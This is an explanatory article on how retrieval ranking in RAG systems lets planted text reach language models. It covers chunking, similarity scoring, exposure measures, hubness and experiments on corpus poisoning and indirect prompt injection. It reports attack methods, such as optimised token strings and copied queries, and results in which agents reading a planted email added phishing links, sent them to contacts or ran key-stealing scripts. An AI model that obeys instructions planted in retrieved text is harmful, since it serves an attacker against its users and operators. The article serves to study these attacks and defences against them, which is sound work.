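# How relevance ranking amplifies planted text in retrieval-augmented generation

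## How retrieval decides what a language model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by searching a document collection for passages and giving them to a language model along with the question. The model can then use information added to a mailbox, a set of manuals or the web after its training ended. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) and showed that replacing the document index updated the system's knowledge without retraining. Web-search chatbots, coding assistants that look up documentation and office assistants that answer from company files now use RAG.

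More people can usually add text to the collection than can prompt the model directly. A customer can file a ticket, a stranger can send an email, and anyone can publish a web page. The search may then add their text to the prompt, but only if it ranks well. Ranking therefore determines whether the model receives a piece of text, for which questions, and alongside how much other material.

### From document to prompt

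Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts each document into chunks, which it indexes and retrieves separately. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, which documents a commercial search service, gives defaults of 800 tokens (words or parts of words) per chunk and a 400-token overlap between neighbouring chunks, so most sentences in a long file appear in two chunks. Because the system ranks each chunk on its own, one paragraph of a document can reach the prompt without the rest.

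An embedding model then turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that works as a position in space. Training moves the embedding of a question closer to those of passages that answer it and farther from those of unrelated passages. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (Bruch, Gai and Ingber, 2022) explains that this design scales because a document's embedding does not depend on the query. The system can compute and store millions of document embeddings in advance, then embed only the question when a user asks it.

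The retriever now scores each chunk by how closely its embedding $d$ points in the same direction as the query's embedding $q$. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Some systems skip the division and use the dot product alone, which gives the same result when all vectors have length 1.

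Suppose someone asks when the library opens on Saturday, and the embedding of that question is (4, 3), a vector of length 5. The collection holds five chunks.

| Chunk | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| A. The library's page of Saturday hours | (12, 5) | 63 / (5 × 13) = 0.97 |
| B. A visitor's comment giving the wrong Saturday hours | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| C. A notice about holiday closures | (5, 12) | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |
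| D. How to renew a library card | (0, 2) | 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.60 |
| E. The café's soup recipe | (−3, 4) | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0.00 |

The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k. With k set to 3, it returns A, B and C, so the model receives the wrong hours along with the right ones. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have far more dimensions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a study of planted instructions, used embedding models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions.

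The value of k varies a good deal. OpenAI's search service returns 10 results by default and at most 50. Its file-search tool returns up to 20 chunks by default. At 800 tokens each, that is up to 16,000 tokens of other people's text. Unless the operator also sets a minimum score, weak matches fill any places left after the good ones. At k = 4, for example, the library-card page would also be included.

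Chunks can also be scored with BM25, an older and still popular method based on the words a chunk shares with the query. Each query word that occurs in the chunk adds to the score, and rare words add more than common ones. A correction for length keeps long chunks from ranking higher just because they contain more words. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before: in a chunk of average length, a word that occurs $n$ times contributes $n/(n+k_1)$ of its maximum, where $k_1$ is a constant that the operator sets. At $k_1$ = 1.5, one occurrence contributes 40% and ten contribute 87%. BM25 needs exact matches, so it misses typos and synonyms. OpenAI's guide illustrates the difference between word matching and embeddings with the question "When did we go to the moon?". A sentence about the first lunar landing scores 0% on a simple word-overlap measure and 65% by embeddings, while a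 sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on word overlap and 28% by embeddings.

Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the results. One common way is a weighted sum, $\alpha f_{\text{sem}} + (1-\alpha) f_{\text{lex}}$, where $f_{\text{sem}}$ is the embedding score, $f_{\text{lex}}$ the BM25 score and $\alpha$ a weight between 0 and 1. BM25 scores have no upper limit, so the system first rescales both sets to a common range. The other common way, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only positions. Each list gives a chunk 1/(60 + rank), where 60 is the usual default but can be changed, and the system adds the two values. Bruch and colleagues object that this discards the distances between scores, and weighted sums beat it in their tests. Under rank fusion, a planted chunk that barely tops a list gets the same value from that list as one that tops it by a wide margin.

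Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that scores the query and one candidate chunk as a pair. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) describes a trade between the retriever's speed and the reranker's accuracy. Microsoft, whose Azure AI Search uses both stages, says the reranker can only reorder what the retriever found. So a reranker may move planted text down the list, but it cannot bring back a good document that planted text has already pushed out of the candidates.

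The last step is assembling the prompt. In the 2020 design, the model processed the question with one passage at a time, and the system combined the resulting probabilities. Current chatbots put the operator's instructions, the retrieved chunks and the user's question into one text. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, trace the security problem to this step, where everything becomes a single stream of tokens and no mechanism at run time separates the operator's instructions from a stranger's text. Fine-tuning can make a model more resistant to instructions from low-trust sources, as they acknowledge, but it does not enforce that separation.

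### What the score measures

The relevance score measures how similar a passage is to the query. Truth affects the score only to the extent that true passages resemble questions more than false ones do, and the evidence suggests that they barely do when the wording is close.

Wu and colleagues tested this with a benchmark in which each item offers one true continuation of a text and three false ones that differ in a small detail. They compared each of a dozen retrievers and rerankers with the general language model it was built from. The general models picked the true continuation 60–70% of the time, while the retrievers typically did so 25–35% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. When GPT-4.1 reworded the true continuations to resemble the query as little as possible while keeping their meaning, one retriever and one reranker got only about 30% of the items they had previously answered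 correctly. The test is harsh, since developers train retrievers to find passages on a topic, not to choose between nearly identical ones. But a planted falsehood can easily be nearly identical to the true passage, as chunk B is to chunk A.

Retrievers can even rank a document that resembles the question above one that answers it. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents for 250 questions. One document held the answer in the middle of unrelated text. The other was short and repeated the name in the question, but did not contain the answer. The retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in fewer than 10% of cases. This is a worst case, because the researchers designed the documents to combine every weakness they had found. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found a related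 bias in eight retrievers, which give higher scores to passages that name an answer the model already rates as likely, even when the passage states the wrong relation.

The formula doesn't include authorship either, so the visitor's comment and the library's own page are scored in the same way. An operator who wants the source to count has to add it separately. *MIRAGE* (2026), a defence against misinformation in RAG, does so with a trust weight that runs from 0.90 for Wikipedia down to 0.20 for forums. This weight is secondary and cannot override agreement among several sources. Such weights describe the site rather than the writer, which limits their use on sites that anyone can edit.

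The relevance score also doesn't measure whether a text is allowed to instruct the model. A passage can match a question very well and still lack that permission. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) states that "Publishers can embed instructions without authority over the application".

### The attacker, and two kinds of planted text

The attacker in this threat model can only add text to the collection, such as a web page that the system indexes, an email, a support ticket or a shared file. The attacker cannot change the retriever, the language model or the user's question. Through EchoLeak, a vulnerability registered in 2025, a planted email could extract sensitive data without any action by the user, which suggests that attacks by email are a risk outside the laboratory.

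Studies differ in what other access they give the attacker. In Chang and colleagues' study, the attacker can plant one item and cannot see the other documents, but can send text to the embedding model through its public interface and see the resulting embeddings. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) re-ran an older attack that requires the retriever's internal parameters and a large sample of real user queries. Anyone can get the parameters if the operator uses a published open-source retriever. Real queries are harder to get, and Li and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume the attacker has them.

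Planted text comes in two kinds:

- *Indirect prompt injection* hides instructions in material that the model will process. A comment on the library's site might ask any assistant that reads it to end its answer with a line about ducks. If the user gets a duck, the model has followed a stranger's instruction as though it came from the user or the operator.
- *Knowledge poisoning* plants a false claim. Chunk B, if somebody wrote it on purpose, is an example: it gives no orders, and the model goes wrong by doing what its operator wants, which is to answer from the documents.

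Planted text can contain instructions to the model, false information, or both. Either kind must pass the same relevance ranking to reach the model. Instructions are easier to spot afterwards, because a request addressed to an assistant looks odd on a page of opening hours, while a wrong opening time looks normal.

### How researchers measure it

Exposure is the share of queries for which planted text enters the prompt, and Exposure@k is that share when the system admits k chunks. If the visitor's comment reaches the top three for 40 of 100 questions, Exposure@3 is 0.40. Context share is the fraction of the retrieved material that the attacker planted, which is one chunk in three in the library example. Both measures depend on how the system ranks the chunks.

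Attack success rate is the share of target queries for which the system produces the output the attacker wanted. Chang and colleagues count a query as a success only if the system gives the target answer when the planted text is in the collection and does not give it when the text is absent. This excludes answers the model would have produced anyway.

Planted pages can reach a language model (exposure) much more often than the model carries out the planted task (success). Zhou and colleagues ran 104 cases in which the planted page had reached the top five, and could not confirm that either of two small language models carried out the planted task in any of them. They settled on their test for success only after seeing preliminary results, so this is weak evidence about the models, but it is still a good reason to keep the two measures separate.

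Two further measures, from ordinary search research, describe how well retrieval serves honest users. Recall@k is the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first k. NDCG@10 gives more weight to relevant documents near the top. A relevant document at rank $i$ adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$, and the sum over the first ten ranks is divided by the sum for the best possible order, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that chunks A and C are the relevant ones for the library question. Both are in the top three, so Recall@3 is 1. They are at ranks one and three, so their sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order would put them at ranks one and two, for a sum of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so NDCG@10 is 0.92. Both scores are high even though a third of what the model receives is false, so an operator who monitors only search quality could easily miss the planted chunk.

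Papers use different names for the same measure, which can mislead readers who compare them. Chang and colleagues report "Recall@5", but they mean the share of queries for which the planted item is among the five results, which is Exposure@5. A value near 1 would be a good result in a search paper, but here it means that the planted item is retrieved for nearly every query. Li and colleagues call the same quantity the "top-k attack success rate", although their experiments stop at retrieval and don't test a language model's answers.

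## What the ranking rule implies for entry, repetition and share of the prompt

A retriever that keeps the k highest-scoring chunks includes a planted chunk only when fewer than k clean chunks score higher. We can use this condition to calculate how many prompts one insertion reaches and how much of a prompt one document can fill, but only with data from experiments.

### Entry

Let $s(q,p)$ be the score of a planted chunk $p$ on a query $q$, and let $c_k(q)$ be the score of the k-th best clean chunk on the same query. Ties aside, the planted chunk enters the top k exactly when

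$$s(q,p) > c_k(q)$$

Chang and colleagues call the right-hand side the corpus competition. It depends on the query, the clean documents, the retriever and k, and nothing in the attacker's text can change it. (Their printed inequality sets the bar at the score of clean chunk number k + 1, which lets in one rival too many. Their definition of corpus competition uses the k-th, which is correct.)

In the library example, the clean chunks score 0.97, 0.86, 0.60 and 0.00, and the visitor's comment scores 0.96. At k = 3, the comment is retrieved because it outscores the third-highest clean chunk, a page on renewing a library card that has nothing to do with the question. At k = 2, it has to outscore the chunk at 0.86 and is still retrieved. It fails only at k = 1, where it would have to outscore the library's own page of Saturday hours.

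So planted text is easier to retrieve on questions that the collection covers thinly. Adding documents raises the score it has to beat only if they score above the current k-th clean chunk. A million more soup recipes would leave that threshold at 0.60, while two more clean pages as close to the question as the page of hours would raise it to 0.97 and keep the comment out. This fits the measurements by Chang and colleagues, in which average competition ranged from about 0.64 to 0.82 in the cases they highlight and the size of the collection had no visible relation to the attack's success.

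The score a planted chunk must beat also falls as k rises, because the twentieth-best clean chunk can't score higher than the fifth-best and may be barely on topic.

An attacker who can't read the collection doesn't know what score a planted chunk must beat to be retrieved. Chang and colleagues prove that finding a short addition that raises the chunk above that score is NP-hard in this case, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. The attacker can still try to raise the chunk's score as far as possible, without knowing whether it will be enough.

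### Repetition

An attacker only has to write a planted chunk once. It stays in the collection until someone removes it, and it enters the prompt for every query where it ranks high enough to be retrieved.

A hypothetical service receives 10,000 queries a day, searches 1,000,000 chunks and admits k = 5 chunks per query. It fills 50,000 places a day, so the average chunk fills 0.05 places a day, or one every 20 days. A planted chunk that wins a place on 3% of queries would fill 300 places a day, which is 6,000 times the average. If nobody finds it, it would fill 9,000 places in a month.

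For the people who use the service, the 300 prompts a day that the planted text reaches matter more than the factor of 6,000, which sounds more alarming than it should. The factor is large partly because the average chunk appears so rarely. At most 50,000 of the million chunks can appear on any one day, so at least 95% of them appear in no prompt that day. A clean page on a popular subject could also be retrieved for 3% of queries. The factor grows with the collection, so with ten million chunks it would be 60,000, although the planted text would still reach 300 prompts a day.

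The 3% itself depends on what people ask. If 3% of the questions concern travel expenses, a planted chunk that wins on all of those and on nothing else has an exposure of 3%. So does a chunk that wins on a tenth of the questions about a subject that makes up 30% of the traffic. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, make this dependence explicit by writing exposure as a probability:

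$$\Pr_{q\sim D}\left[\,P_{\text{adv}}\cap \text{Top-}k(q)\neq\emptyset\,\right]$$

Here $D$ is the query distribution and $P_{\text{adv}}$ is the set of planted passages. The expression is the chance that at least one planted passage is in the top k for a query drawn from $D$. The same passage can have an exposure near 1 over questions about one public figure and near 0 over all user queries, so an exposure figure means little without its query set.

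Ben-Tov and Sharif also show what kind of passage does well over a set of queries $Q$. When the score is a dot product, the passage's average score equals its dot product with the average of the query embeddings:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E(q)\cdot E(p)=\left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E(q)\right)\cdot E(p)$$

Among passages whose embeddings have the same length, the one whose embedding points in the direction of the mean query embedding has the highest average relevance score across the queries. In tests, passages with higher average scores entered the top k more often. But a passage with a high average may still never enter the top k, because passages are ranked separately for each query.

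Suppose that half the queries concern visas and half concern soup, and that the two groups of embeddings are at right angles. A passage halfway between them scores 0.71 on every query. A passage about visas alone scores 1 on half the queries and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.5. If the threshold for retrieval is 0.65 for every query, the halfway passage is always retrieved. If the threshold is 0.75, it is never retrieved, while the visa passage is still retrieved for half the queries. A single passage can therefore cover a narrow subject much more easily than a broad mixture of questions, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that broad mixtures required far more planted passages.

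### Hubness

Some points are retrieved for far more queries than others even when nobody has planted anything. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied this effect, called hubness, in *Hubs in Space* by counting how often each point in a data set appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. The counts add up to k times the number of points, so hubs, which appear on very many nearest-neighbour lists, leave fewer places for the rest. Some points, called antihubs, therefore appear on almost none.

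One experiment used 10,000 random points from a uniform distribution and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of other points. The skewness of these counts is 0 when their distribution is symmetrical and grows as a few points appear far more often than the rest. With straight-line distance, it was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. Embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but for real data what matters is the number of directions in which the data actually vary, which is smaller.

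A point near the mean of the data is, on average, closer to the other points than a point farther out is. This is true in any number of dimensions, but Radovanović and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the advantage grows with the number of dimensions. They compare a point at the typical distance from the mean with one that is two standard deviations closer, and show that the gap between their average distances to the rest of the data widens as dimensions are added. The central point therefore appears on more and more lists of nearest neighbours.

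Real data usually form clusters, and the hubs tend to sit near their centres. The study's 50 real data sets included six text collections, all of which had skewed counts, with skewness values from 1.2 to 8.8. The study represented documents by their word counts because it predates today's learned embeddings.

An exception is that normally distributed points showed no marked hubness under cosine distance, a measure used in retrieval. Such points surround the origin evenly, so no direction is more central than another. Learned embeddings can be much less evenly spread, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers whose embeddings cluster in one part of the space tended to be more vulnerable to planted passages.

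Hubness matters for repetition because a planted item in a hub's position would rank first for many queries, including ones the attacker never considered. The clearest figures come from image search. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) searched 5,000 images with 25,000 captions, so each image ranked first for five captions on average. The most frequent natural hub ranked first for 102 captions. An image that the researchers had altered slightly, using only 100 of the captions, ranked first for more than 21,000.

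That result doesn't apply directly to documents. An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts but must change text a whole token at a time, so there may be no readable passage at the position that would win most often.

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, apply the idea to the indexes that RAG systems search. They say that hubs typically appear in the results for 20–50% of queries or more, and normal documents for 2–5%. The range for normal documents is hard to reconcile with their setting of k = 20, which gives an average of 2–5% only in a collection of 400 to 1,000 items. Their test collections held about 5,000, where the average is 0.4%. In a collection of a million, it would be 0.002%.

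They also ran their detector, which gives each item an anomaly score, on a million passages from real web pages with nothing planted among them. Even the thousand most suspicious passages scored below 10, while hubs they had made for other tests scored 13 to 17. This suggests that natural hubs are much weaker than deliberate ones. However, the deliberate hubs came from far smaller collections, and the researchers had optimised many of them directly as embeddings instead of writing documents that produce them.

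A hub can also be limited to one subject. A chunk that is retrieved for every medical question and no others may have a modest retrieval count across all queries, so an operator who looks only at the total could miss it.

Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness doesn't occur when two points count as neighbours whenever they are within a fixed distance of each other. The equivalent in retrieval would be to admit every chunk above a minimum score instead of the best k. This might reduce accidental hubs, but a planted chunk that scores high on many queries would still be admitted for all of them.

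### Share of the prompt

A single planted chunk can take only one of the k places, but a long document can take several because each of its chunks is ranked separately.

The entry condition extends to this case. Let $s_j(q)$ be the score of the j-th best planted chunk. The top k contains at least j planted chunks exactly when

$$s_j(q) > c_{k-j+1}(q)$$

At k = 5, the best planted chunk must outscore the fifth-best clean chunk to enter the prompt. The second-best planted chunk must outscore the fourth-best clean chunk, and each further place is harder to win because it requires displacing a better clean chunk. To fill all five places, the weakest of the five planted chunks must outscore the best clean chunk in the collection.

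Suppose the planted document in the hypothetical service fills three of the five places on the queries where it appears. It then supplies 60% of the retrieved material. If the operator raises k from 5 to 20 and still retrieves only those three planted chunks, the share falls to 15%. But a larger k also lowers the score a chunk needs to be retrieved, so more chunks of the same document may get in.

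| Chunks admitted (k) | Planted | Clean | Context share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 20 | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |

A document doesn't have to be unusually long to produce eight chunks. With chunks of 800 tokens and an overlap of 400, three chunks cover 1,600 tokens and eight cover 3,600. Because of the overlap, one false sentence can take up two places. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, point out that smaller chunks may separate a false claim from the text around it and, if they overlap, give it more chances to be retrieved.

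An attacker can also spread the text over several documents. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) examines an attack that depends on the retriever returning several weak planted documents together, which becomes more likely as k rises. A cap on chunks per source would restrict one long document but wouldn't stop ten short ones posted from different accounts.

This concentration is not visible in averages over all traffic. If the document fills three of the five places on 3% of queries, planted text makes up only 1.8% of everything the service retrieves in a day, but it makes up most of the retrieved material in each of the 300 affected prompts.

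### The effect of k

As long as the ranking stays fixed and there is no reranker, the top 20 contains everything that was in the top 5. Raising k can therefore never lower recall or exposure, because no relevant document or planted chunk drops out. Pereira and colleagues observed the expected increase in exposure when they raised k from 2 to 5. An operator who raises k to retrieve more good passages also risks retrieving more planted ones, because both come from the same ranked list.

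Raising k can increase or decrease the planted share of the context. A single planted chunk that ranks fourth has a share of 0 at k = 3, 25% at k = 4, 20% at k = 5 and 5% at k = 20. The share rises when planted chunks make up a larger fraction of the added places than of the places already filled. In the last row of the table, planted chunks took five of the 15 added places (33%), less than their previous share of 60%, so their share fell to 40%.

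Retrieving fewer chunks (a lower k) keeps planted text out of more prompts but usually gives it a larger share of the ones it enters. At k = 1, a planted chunk that gets in is the only retrieved text the model receives. Whether a low or high k is safer depends on how the language model responds to a mix of true and false passages, which can't be inferred from the ranking rule.

Filters can break the assumption of a fixed list. The filter that Zhou and colleagues tested skips suspicious pages and refills the ten places from further down the ranking. If it wrongly removes a clean page from the top ten, a planted page in eleventh place can move up into the prompt. For this reason, their measure of the filter's benefit can be negative for individual queries.

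A reranker adds a second cutoff. The retriever passes on n candidates, and the reranker chooses k of them for the prompt. To reach the prompt, a planted chunk must be among the n candidates and then beat the k-th best clean candidate on the reranker's score. Increasing n makes it easier to become a candidate but also adds clean competitors at the reranking stage.

Increasing n, the number of candidates the reranker receives, can raise or lower exposure to planted text. A planted chunk that the retriever ranks thirtieth can't reach the prompt when n is 20, but it might when n is 50. A planted chunk ranked third is a candidate in both cases, but when n is 50, the reranker compares it with 30 more chunks and may score enough of them higher to keep it out of the prompt. Recall can also rise or fall, since the reranker may score a new candidate above a relevant document. If n stays fixed and only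 k, the number of chunks placed in the prompt, increases, exposure and recall can only stay the same or rise.

### Where the reasoning stops

The ranking rule doesn't determine either score in the entry inequality. The 3% in the example was an assumption, and real values can differ widely between systems that follow the same rule. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, planted one optimised passage at a time in two collections and counted the test queries for which it reached the top 20. With the Contriever retriever, it did so for 84% of queries in one collection and 75% in the other. With four other retrievers, including a version of Contriever that had been trained further, the figure was between 0 and 2.4%. Planted text may not be retrieved at all if nobody has adapted it to the query. In Chang and colleagues' tests, plain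 planted instructions never reached the top five.

The inequality is also slightly idealised. Habler and colleagues describe how vector databases commonly use approximate search, which can miss a chunk whose score is high enough for retrieval.

Getting a planted document into the prompt does not determine the answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) compared four retrievers while keeping the planted documents and the language model the same. The attack's success did not rise steadily with the share of queries on which a planted document ranked first. The arithmetic also can't show whether a false claim in three chunks out of five misleads the language model more often than the same claim in one.

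## Experiments on whether planted text is retrieved

Researchers measure how often planted text is retrieved by adding it to public test collections and running the queries that come with them. Their experiments indicate that an attacker who knows a question in advance can usually get a text into the results for that question, but that getting the same text into the results for many different questions is much harder with most retrievers.

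### Passages optimised against a known retriever

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues attempted the harder task, giving the attacker the retriever's parameters and a large set of real queries. For Natural Questions, a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, that set contained 132,803 questions. A program chose the words of each planted 50-token passage to raise its average score over a group of similar questions. The researchers then ran 3,452 test questions that the program had never used and counted those for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20 (Exposure@20).

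Li and colleagues later ran the same code again. The table gives the original percentage first and the rerun second.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84 / 80 | 98 / 97 | 99 / 99 |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5 / 48 | 53 / 84 | 81 / 96 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 19 / 7 |
| DPR, trained on several collections | 0 / 0 | 11 / 7 | 28 / 24 |
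| ANCE | 1 / 1 | 15 / 14 | 34 / 35 |

When Zhong and colleagues planted 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, all five retrievers returned planted text for at least half of the test questions. Li and colleagues reran the experiment with at most 50 passages, so they did not test this result.

The rerun broadly confirms the original results, with one large exception, the further-trained Contriever. In 2023 it looked almost immune to a single planted passage, but in the rerun one passage was retrieved for 48% of questions. Li and colleagues suspect a misprint and wrote to ask, but got no reply. A single misprint wouldn't explain the gaps at 10 and 50 passages, or the one on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, where the figure for 50 passages rose from 35% to 95%. Extra training seems to have protected this retriever much less than the original paper suggested.

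Li and colleagues also cut the computing time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes with little loss of effectiveness. At those rates, 500 passages would take 125 hours on one graphics processor instead of 2,000.

Attack results on Contriever are a poor guide to how other retrievers behave. Contriever scores passages by dot product, which rewards longer embeddings as well as closer alignment with the query, and the program that optimises planted passages exploits this. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, planted passages had an average embedding length of 8.5, against 1.7 for ordinary passages. With Dragon+, a newer retriever that resisted the attack better, the lengths were 71 and 66. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of Contriever's passage embeddings at 1.75, the attack's success fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. They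 don't report optimising new passages against the capped scores, so an attacker who knew about the cap might do better. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers and found that those using dot product were more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity, which ignores length. They call Contriever abnormally vulnerable.

The optimised passages worked on collections they weren't written for, but hardly ever on other retrievers. Zhong and colleagues optimised fifty passages on Natural Questions and tested them on other collections, using Contriever throughout. At least one of the passages reached the top 20 for 94% of questions in FiQA, a collection about finance, and for 70% in ArguAna, a collection of arguments. When the researchers tested passages on a different retriever from the one they were optimised for, the success rate was below 0.5% between similar models and zero between different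 families. Li and colleagues also found that success rates across retrievers were mostly zero.

BM25, which matches words, retrieved none of the fifty planted passages for any question, whether the researchers had optimised them for Contriever or for BM25 itself. This is reassuring only about broad attacks, because the passages had to serve whole groups of questions with few words in common. A text aimed at one known question can use that question's words.

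### One planted item for one known question

Chang and colleagues gave the attacker access only to the embedding service, not to the retriever's parameters, but let the attacker know the exact question. They took 100 questions from each of 11 collections in BEIR, a standard set of search benchmarks. For each question, they planted one item and checked whether it entered the top five results.

Every item contained the same instruction, which told the model to answer "Yes" to any question. In the main tests, the instruction followed a short string of tokens that an automated search had chosen to bring the item's embedding closer to the question's. The item usually ranked in the top five with ten of these tokens added, but never did in any collection without them.

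| Collection | Exposure@5 with ten added tokens |
|---|---|
| NFCorpus, HotpotQA, DBPedia, SCIDOCS, SciFact | 100% |
| FEVER | 99.8% |
| Natural Questions | 98.6% |
| FiQA | 97.8% |
| TREC-COVID | 87.6% |
| ArguAna | 77.5% |
| MS MARCO | 74.0% |

The average is 94.1%, although the paper's text gives 95.6%. Shorter additions did worse, averaging 63% for five tokens and 28% for three. Copying the question into the item, a simpler trick from earlier work, was less effective, reaching only about 20% on ArguAna. The search cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question on commercial embedding services.

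The unoptimised text that was never retrieved was an instruction unrelated to the question. False claims about the question's subject were retrieved far more often. In a separate test with a version of Contriever, they entered the top five without any added text for 56% of questions on Natural Questions, 46% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. So a plausible false claim on the right subject may be retrieved without the optimisation that hidden instructions generally need.

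#### Competition and collection size

The size of the collection didn't predict success. Every planted item was retrieved from HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million passages, while ArguAna, which has fewer than 9,000, was the second hardest to attack. The scores of the competing clean documents were a better predictor. On NFCorpus, where every attack succeeded, the fifth-best clean document scored about 0.64 on average. On MS MARCO, it averaged about 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed.

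Those two averages are close enough that a few closely matching documents could decide whether planted text is retrieved. An operator can record the score of the k-th result for common questions to measure this competition without staging an attack. But 0.82 isn't a safe level in general, because embedding models spread their scores differently.

#### Other embedding models

The study's main experiments cover 18 of the 88 possible combinations of 11 collections and eight embedding models. They test all 11 collections with one small open model and compare all eight models only on FiQA. There, Chang and colleagues report near-perfect retrieval for every model, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. In a later test on the same collection, however, retrieval for OpenAI's model started at 80%.

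An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model the system uses has to guess. Additions optimised on the smallest of the Qwen3 models got the item into the top five for only 10% of questions on OpenAI's model. Additions optimised on OpenAI's model did so for an average of 74% of questions across models, and for more than 60% on every model except Contriever. That average appears to include OpenAI's own model, which would raise it. Additions also transferred well within the Qwen family. These results are much better for an attacker than the near-zero transfer in the earlier studies, but the earlier passages had to match hundreds or thousands of questions, while Chang and colleagues' item has to match only one.

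Moving the added tokens elsewhere in the item had little effect for most models, whose figures stayed above 50%, but the figure for OpenAI's model fell from 80% to nearly zero. It recovered to 60% when the researchers optimised the tokens for their new position at the end of the text.

#### Defences

Chang and colleagues tried three simple defences, each of which either had little effect or failed once the attacker prepared for it. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered exposure by less than ten percentage points on most collections. It helped most on TREC-COVID, where exposure fell to about 44%. When the attacker optimised the planted items for several wordings at once, exposure returned to its earlier level.

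A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, did not reliably identify planted text. On FiQA, planted items initially averaged 154 and clean documents 47, but a simple change to the planted text lowered its average to 14, making it more predictable than the clean documents. Hiding random tokens had almost no effect on exposure. Hiding exactly the tokens that the attacker had added did reduce it, but a defender wouldn't know which ones they were.

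### What models did with the retrieved items

Chang and colleagues then passed the results to 11 open language models from the Qwen3, LLaMA-3 and Vicuna families, testing them on the 11 collections. Attack success rates were close to 100% for most combinations and lower on MS MARCO, where fewer items reached the model. Larger models were no safer, and models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable.

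The results were far more mixed with agents (language models that can use tools). The researchers asked ten questions about common subjects in one person's mailbox from the Enron email archive, planted one email per question and ran each test five times. The table shows the version that combined optimised tokens with a copy of the question, which brought the planted email into the top five in at least 98% of cases for every task.

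| What the planted email told the agent to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Add a phishing link to an email draft | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the planted instructions into the draft | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run a script that steals a key, with one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run a script that steals a key, with several agents | 80% | 36% |

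Retrieval was nearly constant across these tasks, so the differences in success rate, which ranged from 2% to 98%, came from the models' behaviour. Chang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o ran the script so much more often in the multi-agent system because the agent that executes code received the request from another agent and never saw the planted email. They also changed the planted instructions slightly for that system, which may also have affected the result. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to the same emails.

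The agents often rewrote the user's question before searching, so the planted email had to match a query the attacker hadn't seen. The optimised tokens still got the email retrieved in every task. But a plain copy of the user's question also put the email in the top five every time in all but one task. In that task, the email carried self-copying instructions and reached the top five 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. In this mailbox, an attacker who could guess the user's question had little need to optimise the tokens.

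### One item for many questions

Chang and colleagues made a different planted item for each of 1,100 questions and tested it on that question, so the 94% average from BEIR is not the share of questions that a single item reached. We can't tell from their experiment whether an item written for a question about the library's Saturday hours would also appear when a visitor asks about parking. Their closest test used rewordings of the same question.

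Ben-Tov and Sharif use one attack method to compare narrow and broad targets. Their attacker has the retriever's parameters but can't read the collection. When the attacker targeted one known question, the planted passage consistently ranked first. When the target is a whole subject, such as Harry Potter, the attacker has a sample of questions and tries to get planted text retrieved for other questions on that subject. In one test, a single passage entered the top 10 for more than 65% of the unseen questions. Across their wider tests, planting passages equal to at most 0.0001% of the collection was enough to reach the top results for most questions on a subject. In a collection the size of MS MARCO, that would be about nine passages.

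Targeting questions on every subject at once was much harder, but still possible with enough passages. Zhong and colleagues had similar results. With DPR, one passage reached none of the test questions, and 50 reached at most 28%.

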